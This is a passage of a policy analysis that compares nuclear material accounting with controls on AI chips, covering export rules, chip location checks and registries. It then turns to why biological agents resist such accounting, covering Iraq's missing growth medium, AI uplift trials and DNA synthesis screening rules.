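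12,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 16) = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number of H100s or H200s. Linked data centres count as one.

The rule considers who owns a customer as well as where the customer is located. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it covers intermediaries who train models for companies from restricted countries. If a data centre operator won't identify its customers, the supplier has to assume they are restricted. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed if the data centre starts renting them to a restricted company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt on certain conditions.

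Even so, 750 chips can perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP each. A Chinese company that rented just under the limit could match the training compute of Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months. The rule is therefore better suited to slowing the largest Chinese projects than to preventing capable ones.

It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the American government considers likely routes for diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the transactions appear in monthly reports. These reports list the product, the number of chips, the parties and the destination, so they amount to a small part of a chip registry.

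### Checking location by signal delay

Export licences say where a chip should be. Several researchers have proposed checking where it is by timing its replies to a signal. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which answers with a digital signature that proves its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time t between message and reply gives a maximum distance:

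distance ≤ speed × t ÷ 2

Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is therefore at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may just be congested. The test also can't distinguish between nearby places on opposite sides of a border, such as Singapore and Johor, and it depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Like a seal, though, it gives a useful warning when something changes. If a chip that used to reply in 5 milliseconds stops replying, that is a good reason to inspect it in person.

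Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that the software update might cost Nvidia less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or the price of 80 to 400 H100s.

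Cost is therefore a weak objection, and trust is a more serious one. Foreign customers may not want hardware that reports its location to the US government, and some might buy from Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia replied that the chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. Delay checks require neither. But without a kill switch, they can only indicate that a chip may have moved, and can't stop anyone from using it.

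The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check that exported chips have not been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. That version did not require companies to build in location tracking and accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, but the bill had not yet become law.

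The bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods and gives it up to a year to impose them. One option is periodic audits at the customer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a customer could prepare for a predictable audit, and that nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection doesn't depend on it and is sound. The bill's wording doesn't rule out surprise audits, but it doesn't require them.

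Industry's technical objections have weakened over the year. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had no written confirmation, and Nvidia did not comment.

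Later that month Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its own software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even if all of those are frontier chips, that is about 0.5% of the world's stock. This shows that tracking is possible when customers cooperate, but not how well it would work against a customer who wants to deceive Nvidia. Nvidia also profits from selling the chips it checks.

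### Counting chips and counting plutonium

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium in a processing plant because inspectors can count them. An inspector who expects 8,000 chips and finds 7,990 knows that exactly ten are missing. Plutonium measurements can be off by 1%, and some of the material can get stuck in the pipes.

Disposal would be the weak point in a chip registry. If owners scrapped 2% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips each year, that would be about 400,000 chips, more than three times the number that officials think smugglers have taken to China. The registry would have to confirm that owners had destroyed these chips, or they could easily hide missing chips by reporting them as scrapped.

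Plutonium is easier to control than chips in other ways. It emits radiation, so detectors at a plant's exits can catch someone carrying it out, while a chip in a box emits nothing that distinguishes it from other electronics. Plutonium also moves between only a few licensed sites. Banks, universities, hospitals and start-ups all have ordinary reasons to buy AI chips, so possession alone is rarely suspicious.

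Chips differ from fissile material most in that they have no inspected inventory. In June 2025, IAEA inspectors had verified about 98% of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. For chips, the best public count is Epoch AI's, which relies on company documents, permits and satellite images. Epoch AI looked only for large buildings and matched 15% of frontier chips to particular ones. It traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips with no known owner. Smaller companies probably use most of these for ordinary work, but a million chips could repeat the training of Grok 4 about 25 times a year.

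(The comparison with Iran flatters nuclear safeguards, which cover under 1% of the world's highly enriched uranium.)

Belfield proposes closing the gap in stages, beginning with a unique identifier for every advanced chip and an international registry, followed by records of each transfer and random audits. Registering new chips would be fairly easy because so few factories make them. Governments already collect some of this information, including through the monthly reports to BIS. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. But a registry that starts with new chips would omit the millions already sold, and a national registry would not track chips after they leave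 the country.

Researchers have also proposed chips that meter their own calculations, which would let inspectors check how chips are used as well as where they are. Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for a treaty, including metering, are the least developed. Metering would take 18 months to 4 years to build, and then another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would be ready between 2032 and 2034. Ansari suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, instead of chips that nobody can tamper with.

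Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a few kilograms hidden in the 1990s would be just as dangerous today. A chip hidden in 2022 is already slow by current standards and will eventually fail. Old untracked chips therefore matter less each year to a government trying to stay ahead of its rivals. But while they still work, they may become more useful to a small project that wants only a fixed level of AI ability, because better methods get more out of them.

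## Why is there no biological counterpart to fissile material?

With food and warmth, a hidden trace of bacteria can grow into as much as the equipment will hold, whereas a hidden stockpile of plutonium doesn't grow and chips eventually wear out. That alone would make living agents hard to count. Most also have several independent sources, and the equipment for growing them is standard in medicine, research and the food industry.

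Writers on biological security have contrasted biological weapons with nuclear ones for more than twenty years. *Toward Biological Security* (Chyba, 2002) placed weapons on a spectrum from nuclear to cyber. Nuclear weapons can be controlled fairly well because making weapon-grade material requires reactors or enrichment plants, which are "conspicuous bottlenecks" for any programme. A cyber-attacker needs only one of the world's many networked computers. Chyba put biological weapons between the two and judged them harder to control than chemical weapons.

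David Kay, who had led weapons inspections in Iraq, said in 2003 that the most important engineering secret in the nuclear field was how to scale down the plant that produces fissile material. Such a plant was still large, expensive and usually visible to anyone looking for it. The biological equivalent is microscopic, because every bacterium contains the machinery for making another.

### Forty doublings

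Take a single bacterium of a harmless kind, such as a school laboratory might grow. If each cell divides into two, then N₀ cells become, after n doublings,

N = N₀ × 2^n

Forty doublings turn one bacterium into 2^40, or about 10^12. A typical bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so together they weigh about a gram.

The equation has the same form as the one for a nuclear chain reaction with k equal to 2. But a chain reaction increases the number of fissions while using up an atom of fissile material in each one, whereas a growing culture produces more of the biological material.

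The starting amount therefore hardly matters. Someone who begins with a thousand cells instead of one needs 30 doublings instead of 40, which saves a few hours with a fast-growing bacterium. Unlike a project with half the plutonium it needs for a bomb, a laboratory with half the bacteria it wants can get the rest by waiting for one more doubling.

A stock of plutonium can grow too, because a breeder reactor makes more plutonium than it burns. But doubling the stock typically takes a decade or more and requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant, both of which inspectors know how to find.

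The IAEA can set a significant quantity for plutonium because a bomb builder needs several kilograms at the start and cannot grow them from a smaller amount. For a living agent, the minimum starting quantity, m*, can be a few cells, which is far below the detection limit, d, of any inspection method. Counting containers doesn't solve the problem, because a freezer that held 500 vials still holds 500 after someone grows a culture from a trace of one. Model weights pose the same problem, since copying them leaves the original in place.

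Growth stops when the food or space runs out, so producing a large amount still takes large equipment. Whether this helps a monitor depends on whether the disease is contagious. *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism* (Chyba and Greninger, 2004) argues that an agent that does not pass between people can cause mass casualties only after a good deal of processing and with an effective means of spreading it. An army that wanted such a weapon would probably need a factory. A contagious agent keeps multiplying in the people it infects, so the eventual harm depends little on the amount that leaves the laboratory. Quantity is therefore least useful for detecting the projects that could have the worst outcomes, which are the most important ones to catch.

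The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1975, sets no threshold like the 8 kilograms of plutonium. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, by Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, quotes the treaty's rule, which covers agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. An amount that is normal in a vaccine factory may be inexplicable somewhere else. This is a sensible legal definition, but it gives inspectors no fixed amount to look for, and the treaty has no inspectorate.

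### Toxins are a partial exception

Toxins are poisons that living things make. They do not replicate, so it at least makes sense to ask how much of a toxin someone has. Toxins are also chemicals, and Alexanian and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers them explicitly. Two are on Schedule 1, its strictest list.

In this respect toxins fit the nuclear pattern slightly better than bacteria and viruses do, but still poorly. A working group of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, referred to toxins that can kill an adult in doses of a microgram (a billionth of a kilogram) or less. As with nerve agents, a monitor might notice an arsenal but miss the amount needed for a murder. The toxin does not grow, but the organism that makes it does, so someone could have more next month than an accurate count of finished toxin shows today.

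### Several sources for one organism

Anyone who wants plutonium must get it from a reactor programme, whereas pathogens, the organisms that cause disease, mostly come from nature. Chyba points out that the agents governments have used in weapons programmes ultimately came from natural outbreaks. Hospitals and veterinary laboratories handle pathogens from infected patients and animals, and hundreds of culture collections around the world keep dangerous organisms for research.

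The genetic sequences of many pathogens are also public. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes three linked databases in the United States, Japan and Europe that archive these sequences for anyone studying disease. DNA synthesis can turn some of them back into biological material.

These sources are alternatives, so control of one does not control the rest. Suppose that a monitor has a 90% chance of stopping a given project at any one source. If the project has only one possible source, the monitor stops it nine times in ten. If it has three, and success at each is independent of the others, the chance of stopping it at all three is

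0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

and more than a quarter of projects get through. Nuclear projects also have two main routes to their material, but both run through large plants that the same inspectorate watches.

The arithmetic does not account for some sources being better than others. Chyba thinks existing collections are the easiest source for terrorists, and he proposed international standards for storing and transporting dangerous organisms, through a separate treaty if necessary. Better security at these collections would help by forcing some people to try something harder, at which they might fail, but a project could still use another source.

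Smallpox comes closest to being scarce in the way that plutonium is. It is the only human disease that vaccination has eradicated, and officially the virus exists at just two guarded sites, one in the United States and one in Russia, far fewer than hold plutonium. Chyba and Greninger accept that this scarcity is a real hurdle for anyone who wants to misuse the virus. But in 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention announced that staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s, in a storeroon on a government research campus near Washington. Governments had confined the known stocks to the two official sites in the early 1980s, so the list had been wrong for about thirty years without any accounting system detecting the error. Records could also lose track of a few kilograms of plutonium, but the material would be heavier and radioactive, and someone would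 have to account for it in an annual balance. The smallpox sequence is also public, so guarding the two sites may not always be enough.

### Equipment that breweries use

The supplies and machines for working with organisms are also hard to use as a chokepoint, because their civilian market is so large. Chyba notes that drug factories, biotechnology companies and breweries all use large fermenters, the tanks in which industry grows microbes. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*, a nuclear explosive depends on a small number of key materials, whereas biological materials and equipment are widely used in research, medicine and agriculture, and most of the relevant people work in companies and universities. Dirk van der Kley makes a similar point two decades after Chyba in *Voluntary Weapons Control* (2026), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international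 studies in Singapore. Van der Kley writes that the Biological Weapons Convention has traditionally focused on state-run facilities, but most of today's capacity in virology and synthetic biology is private or academic.

UN inspectors in Iraq found out in the 1990s how many places this involves. To watch for a revival of biological weapons work, they had to monitor about 80 sites in one country, according to the United Nations (1995). The sites included hospitals, universities, vaccine producers, food companies, breweries and distilleries. Iraq had about 20 million people. At the same rate, a world of 8.2 billion people would have

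80 × 8,200 ÷ 20 ≈ 33,000

such sites. That is probably far too low, because Iraq was under sanctions and had little biotechnology. For comparison, Chyba gives figures for 2002 of just over 1,000 facilities under IAEA monitoring and more than 6,000 open to inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Most laboratory supplies have many manufacturers and many acceptable substitutes, since researchers need to keep working when a supplier runs out. A buyer refused by one company can often go to another or do the same work by a different method. Only a handful of sophisticated instruments may come from just a few companies, as with the equipment for advanced chips. If that were true of most laboratory supplies, the large number of sites would matter less.

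Export controls have adapted to this. The Australia Group is an informal group of governments that first met in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members agree on lists of goods, and each then requires licences for exporting them under its own laws. It had 33 members when Chyba wrote in 2002 and has grown since. Its biological lists name particular pathogens and toxins, and they restrict some equipment according to capacity. A fermenter, for instance, needs a licence only above a certain volume. Without that cut-off, officials would have to consider the purchases of every teaching laboratory.

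A capacity limit rests on a guess that a programme worth stopping needs equipment above a certain size. That guess is reasonable for an army but much less so for a small group. In 2002, when governments were worrying more about terrorists, the Australia Group cut the volume at which fermenters need a licence to a fifth of the earlier figure. Fermenters had hardly changed. The group lowered its limit because governments had a different kind of user in mind, whereas American officials revise their limits on chips because the chips get faster.

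A suppliers' club also needs a near-monopoly. By 2004, according to Chyba and Greninger, China had about 20,000 people working in 200 biotechnology laboratories, Singapore was investing billions of dollars in the field, and the Pakistani Atomic Energy Commission was offering to train scientists from other Muslim countries. Export licences do not apply to equipment that a country makes for itself. Chyba and Greninger still want to maintain and extend the controls. They expect the controls to have limited effect, but warn against rejecting a measure because it fails to solve the whole problem. Their position seems right, because a refused licence can delay a government and reveal what it was trying to buy, even if it later finds another supplier.

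Some proposals come closer to nuclear accounting. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, suggested in *A Synthetic Biohazard Non-proliferation Proposal* (2004) that governments license DNA-making machines and track the use of the machines' supplies, citing nuclear regulation as the precedent. The Belfer Center's report recommends that the United States license sensitive laboratory equipment, verify buyers and record every transfer, much as Belfield proposes for chips. A register would make some purchases traceable, and it would be most useful for machines that few companies make. But it would record only the machines, and there is no way to calculate a quantity of weapons from a registered fermenter as one can calculate the number of operations a registered chip can do in a year.

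### Seventeen missing tonnes

UN inspectors made the one serious attempt to draw up a material balance for a biological programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's biological, chemical and long-range missile programmes. Iraq denied having made biological weapons. The inspectors could not count bacteria that might no longer exist, so they tried to account for growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow microbes. Iraq had imported a great deal of it.

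The United Nations' report of April 1995 gives the figures. In 1988 a single Iraqi purchasing agency imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium. Inspectors had accounted for about 22 tonnes, still in storage, which left

39 − 22 = 17 tonnes

with no verified explanation. Iraq said the whole purchase was for hospital laboratories and that someone had ordered far too much by mistake. By its own declarations, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. The purchase would have lasted them 195 years, and the manufacturer guaranteed the product for four or five.

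Iraq said that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals in the provinces, and that rioters had destroyed the material and all the records after the war. All the hospitals that had supposedly received any were in regions with riots. Iraq had not sent these hospitals replacements, though it had tonnes in store. It produced delivery documents but later admitted having "recreated" them. UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the material for weapons and used some of it.

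Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological programme, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). According to a 2002 American intelligence estimate, quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a 2004 US Senate report, Iraq confessed only after inspectors confronted it with irrefutable evidence of excessive purchases of growth medium. This evidence was probably not the only reason. The review in which inspectors tried to account for the medium also strengthened their suspicions about a particular factory, and they went on to interview more than 50 Iraqis, according to a history by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Iraq also wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions, and had offered to discuss the biological question if the inspectors closed their missile and chemical files.

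The discrepancy was good evidence that Iraq's story was false, but much weaker evidence about weapons. The amount of bacteria that a tonne of medium yields depends on the organism, the equipment and the competence of the staff. Some batches fail, and some medium spoils in the drum. Even the account of imports was incomplete, because UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990. After the confession, UNSCOM still estimated that Iraq could have produced two to four times as much of some agents as it had declared.

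UNSCOM never finished accounting for the biological programme. Its January 1999 report, in the *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), gives material balances for missile and chemical weapons but says that none is possible for the biological programme, because there was "no firm basis for either side of such a balance".

Iraqi deception explains part of this failure. Officials had secretly destroyed weapons and materials in 1991 and kept few records that they were willing to show. But they had also lied about missiles, claiming to have destroyed 89 instead of 83 in order to hide engines that Iraq had built itself. Inspectors eventually found that discrepancy because missiles are large and leave wreckage, whereas Iraq's biological programme had few such objects to count.

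After the American invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons and found no biological stockpile. It judged that Iraq had apparently destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Iraq had lied, and there was a real gap in its accounts, but for most of the decade in which governments argued about the missing material, there were probably no weapons left. Iran's unverified uranium leaves a similar doubt, but the IAEA knows that 440.9 kilograms existed and how many weapons that amount could supply.

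The attempt also depended on the scale of Iraq's purchases, because inspectors noticed 39 tonnes of growth medium against a normal use of a fraction of a tonne. A small project would not have stood out, even in Iraq. In a country with a large drug industry, even the 39 tonnes might have looked like an ordinary order. The smallest suspicious amount, d, therefore rises as the industry grows and buys more medium.

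### Is skill the real bottleneck?

Many specialists think that a lack of materials never held biological weapons back. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the fullest case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which compares government programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, with that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She stresses tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down, including much of what an experienced worker notices and corrects. Such knowledge often belongs to a team, so it can disappear when the team breaks up.

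In her account, even a programme with ample money can therefore fail. When the Soviet Union moved an established process to a new plant in Kazakhstan, it took years to make the process work there, even with documents and staff from an older plant. Secrecy, which a hidden group has to maintain, makes success harder still because people who are not allowed to talk to each other cannot learn from each other.

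Chyba and Greninger describe how Aum Shinrikyo, a group with substantial funds and some scientific training, tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax in 1993. The attack failed partly because the group's strain was generally harmless and partly because it never mastered how to spread it. Van der Kley adds that new agents need extensive testing, and he thinks a lone actor who designed one and skipped the tests would most likely end up with a dud.

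Chyba's 2006 survey, *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control*, lists very few biological attacks by groups without state support, though Chyba warns that a lack of motive may explain this as well as a lack of ability. Because few groups have tried, their failures are weak evidence of how often a competent group would succeed.

But a barrier helps monitors only if outsiders can observe it. Aum's incompetence saved lives in 1993 but didn't alert anyone to what the group was doing. If the group had been more skilful, there would still have been no missing material to reveal its work. Nuclear weapons also require tacit knowledge, which some experts regard as a great asset to anyone who has it, but inspectors spend their time on uranium and plutonium because they can weigh them.

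Skill is a poor chokepoint even if it is necessary. A project might need only a handful of skilled people, and they are not scarce. Chyba and Greninger cite an industry estimate that attributed nearly half a million American jobs to biotechnology by about 2000, although only some of those workers would have relevant experience. Governments also cannot confiscate knowledge, and someone who teaches a skill still has it afterwards.

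In one case, governments treated skill as a material to secure. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for programmes that, in Chyba's view, helped keep former weapons scientists from working for hostile governments. The Soviet programme had employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that outsiders could identify, and plenty of them needed a salary. Governments can therefore monitor a known group of specialists with rare experience, but this is much harder when the relevant experience is common in civilian laboratories and the specialists have done nothing to attract attention.

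Skill may also be becoming less important. Chyba argued in 2006 that automation was packaging laboratory procedures so that people could use them without understanding every step. He cited students with little training who had done impressive work in a ten-week programme, though he admitted that turning an organism into a weapon was still difficult. The Belfer Center's report extends the argument to AI, saying that language models can replace some know-how that once took decades to acquire by helping people search the literature and correct mistakes. It describes the remaining physical bottlenecks as real but weakening.

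The best direct test of the claim about AI is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical biology tasks. One group could use AI models, while the other had to rely on the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

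This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. There were only nine successes in all, so a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group. A 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

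Trained biologists may also be a greater concern than novices. They already know how to handle cultures and might need help only with an unfamiliar step or with interpreting a failure. A model's advice could help them more than it helps novices, because they may know enough to recognise when it is wrong, or less, because they have less left to learn. The trial did not address this question. Chyba mentions evidence that al-Qaeda used one microbiologist with a doctorate, and perhaps several people with first degrees, in its search for biological weapons.

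As of early October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. Hong and colleagues ran theirs in the summer of 2025 and released the results in February 2026, after developers had replaced the models tested. Such trials are about the only way to measure how high the skill barrier still is. Each takes months and dozens of volunteers, so if the barrier falls, outsiders may learn of it only from a trial a year later.

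## Can DNA synthesis serve as biology's chokepoint?

An AI model can propose a DNA sequence, but the sequence can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into a molecule. Companies that make DNA to order can read every sequence they make, and they know who ordered it and where they sent the parcel. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these companies as one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how on a computer and the ability to use it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, go further and call synthetic DNA and RNA an "outstanding" chokepoint. (RNA is a close relative of DNA, and some viruses store their genes in it.)

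A DNA order also reveals more about its purpose than most laboratory purchases do, because it specifies the sequence the customer wants. UN inspectors in Iraq could see that 39 tonnes of growth medium was far more than hospitals needed, but they couldn't tell from the medium what anyone had grown in it.

On 3 June 2026, a group of life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published a letter calling for an American law that would require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and keep records of them. They want this partly because people are less likely to misuse an order they know can be traced. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes the letter as a rare point of consensus for such a wide coalition. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, though ChinaTalk points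 out that the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA providers and hardly affects AI developers.

Surprisingly, many DNA providers want binding rules too. Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, argues for them in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a competitor that doesn't screen may win the sale. This argument is partly self-interested. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, among the risks of new legislation. But if companies that screen do lose business to those that don't, voluntary screening will tend to erode, whatever the providers' motives.

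### How a company checks an order

The customer submits a sequence as a string of letters, one for each nucleotide, the chemical unit of DNA. Software compares the string with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and the company checks who the customer is. If neither check raises a concern, the company makes and ships the DNA. If the sequence matches something dangerous, an employee investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use. The company then fills, delays or refuses the order, and may report it to the authorities.

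Most matches come from legitimate orders. Vaccine developers need genes from pathogens, and dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. Suppose that a provider receives 100,000 orders a year, of which one is malicious, and that its software flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Staff then have about 1,000 legitimate orders to review, whether or not the software also flags the malicious one. At two hours each, the reviews take about 2,000 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job.

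This review is also the part of screening that doesn't get cheaper. In WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands*, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, explains that the cost of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening them is more or less fixed, because every near match takes up a highly paid employee's time. If the reviewer in the example costs $150,000 a year, screening adds $1.50 to each order, which is 1.5% of a $100 order but 15% of a $10 order. A company that skips screening can therefore undercut its rivals by a larger percentage as DNA gets cheaper.

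Even a conscientious company may not know how well its screening works. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American group of researchers and companies, says in *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening* that many providers screen their orders but lack tools to measure their systems' performance. A provider that has never refused a dangerous order may be unable to tell whether it received none or missed them all.

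### From an honour system to a federal rule

American companies began screening though no law required it. In 2002 researchers announced that they had synthesised poliovirus chemically, showing that a published sequence could take the place of a sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history there and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. According to *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the early argument for voluntary guidelines was that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when the technology does. Many providers joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. Gammack thinks the protocol is useful but calls the arrangement largely an honour system.

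In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. Under the framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, laboratories with federal life-sciences funding had to buy from providers that followed it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement, NSTM-6, came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after his deadline.

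*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological risks, is the fullest public account of NSTM-6 and its limits. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the US health department will publish the list of suppliers.

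The main changes from the 2024 framework are:

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | recipients of federal life-sciences funding | the same |
| Evidence that screening works | mostly the supplier's own word | NIST verifies screeners and tests them and suppliers with simulated attacks |
| Benchtop synthesizers | controls on their sale | the machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
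| Suspicious orders | suppliers report them | screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

After a violation, a university can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its law against fraud by people it pays.

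Verification is the most important of these changes, because a promise to screen provides little assurance if neither the supplier nor the government can tell whether the software works. Tests by an outside body can show whether it does. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. The policy phases in over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI notes that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

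### Buyers and sellers outside the rule

NSTM-6 doesn't apply to companies, private laboratories or individuals without federal funding, and its penalties don't deter anyone who has no grant to lose. It can therefore affect private buyers only through their suppliers. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that many will, since this would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get dangerous DNA, but nothing requires them to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

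Gronvall had argued years earlier for a requirement on federally funded researchers, because it would turn screening from a cost into a commercial advantage. This should work where federal money accounts for a large share of a supplier's sales. But the requirement is easier to reverse than a law, because a later administration can revise it.

Two main bills in Congress would reach further. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the requirement would cover every provider that sells to American customers, and the government would check compliance with audits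 and simulated attacks. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and is listed as being with the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup bill tracker, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026).

Neither bill had passed by 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to merge them and aim to enact the combined bill early in the next Congress. Both will lapse and need reintroducing unless they pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

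California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state. Gammack credits California for acting but thinks separate state rules would be hard to administer and would do little about DNA from elsewhere.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. Hopkins discusses these efforts and one in New Zealand, and suggests that American rules on market access may spread screening faster than diplomacy would. Foreign companies would have to meet American standards to sell to American customers, and might then apply those standards to all their customers.

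That incentive is weakest for a company that sells mainly at home. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, by the count ChinaTalk gives. That is a share of companies, not of sales, but the number of companies matters more for a chokepoint because a buyer needs only one provider that doesn't screen. ChinaTalk concludes that an American-only system would reduce the risk without eliminating it, and recommends putting screening on the agenda of the AI talks between the American and Chinese governments. It expects agreement on screening to be easier than on AI itself, since neither government has a strong reason to oppose screening and it would put little burden on AI developers.

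Monrad and colleagues have set targets that show how far there is to go. By 2030 they want more than 80% of the companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers only to companies that screen, an order sent to a randomly chosen provider would meet effective screening with a probability of

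0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Because a customer with bad intentions would look for a provider with lax screening, Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave enough uncertainty that such a customer can't easily tell which providers are lax. A public list of certified suppliers makes this harder, although buyers need the list to obey the rule, and a company that isn't on it may still screen orders.

### Machines in the laboratory

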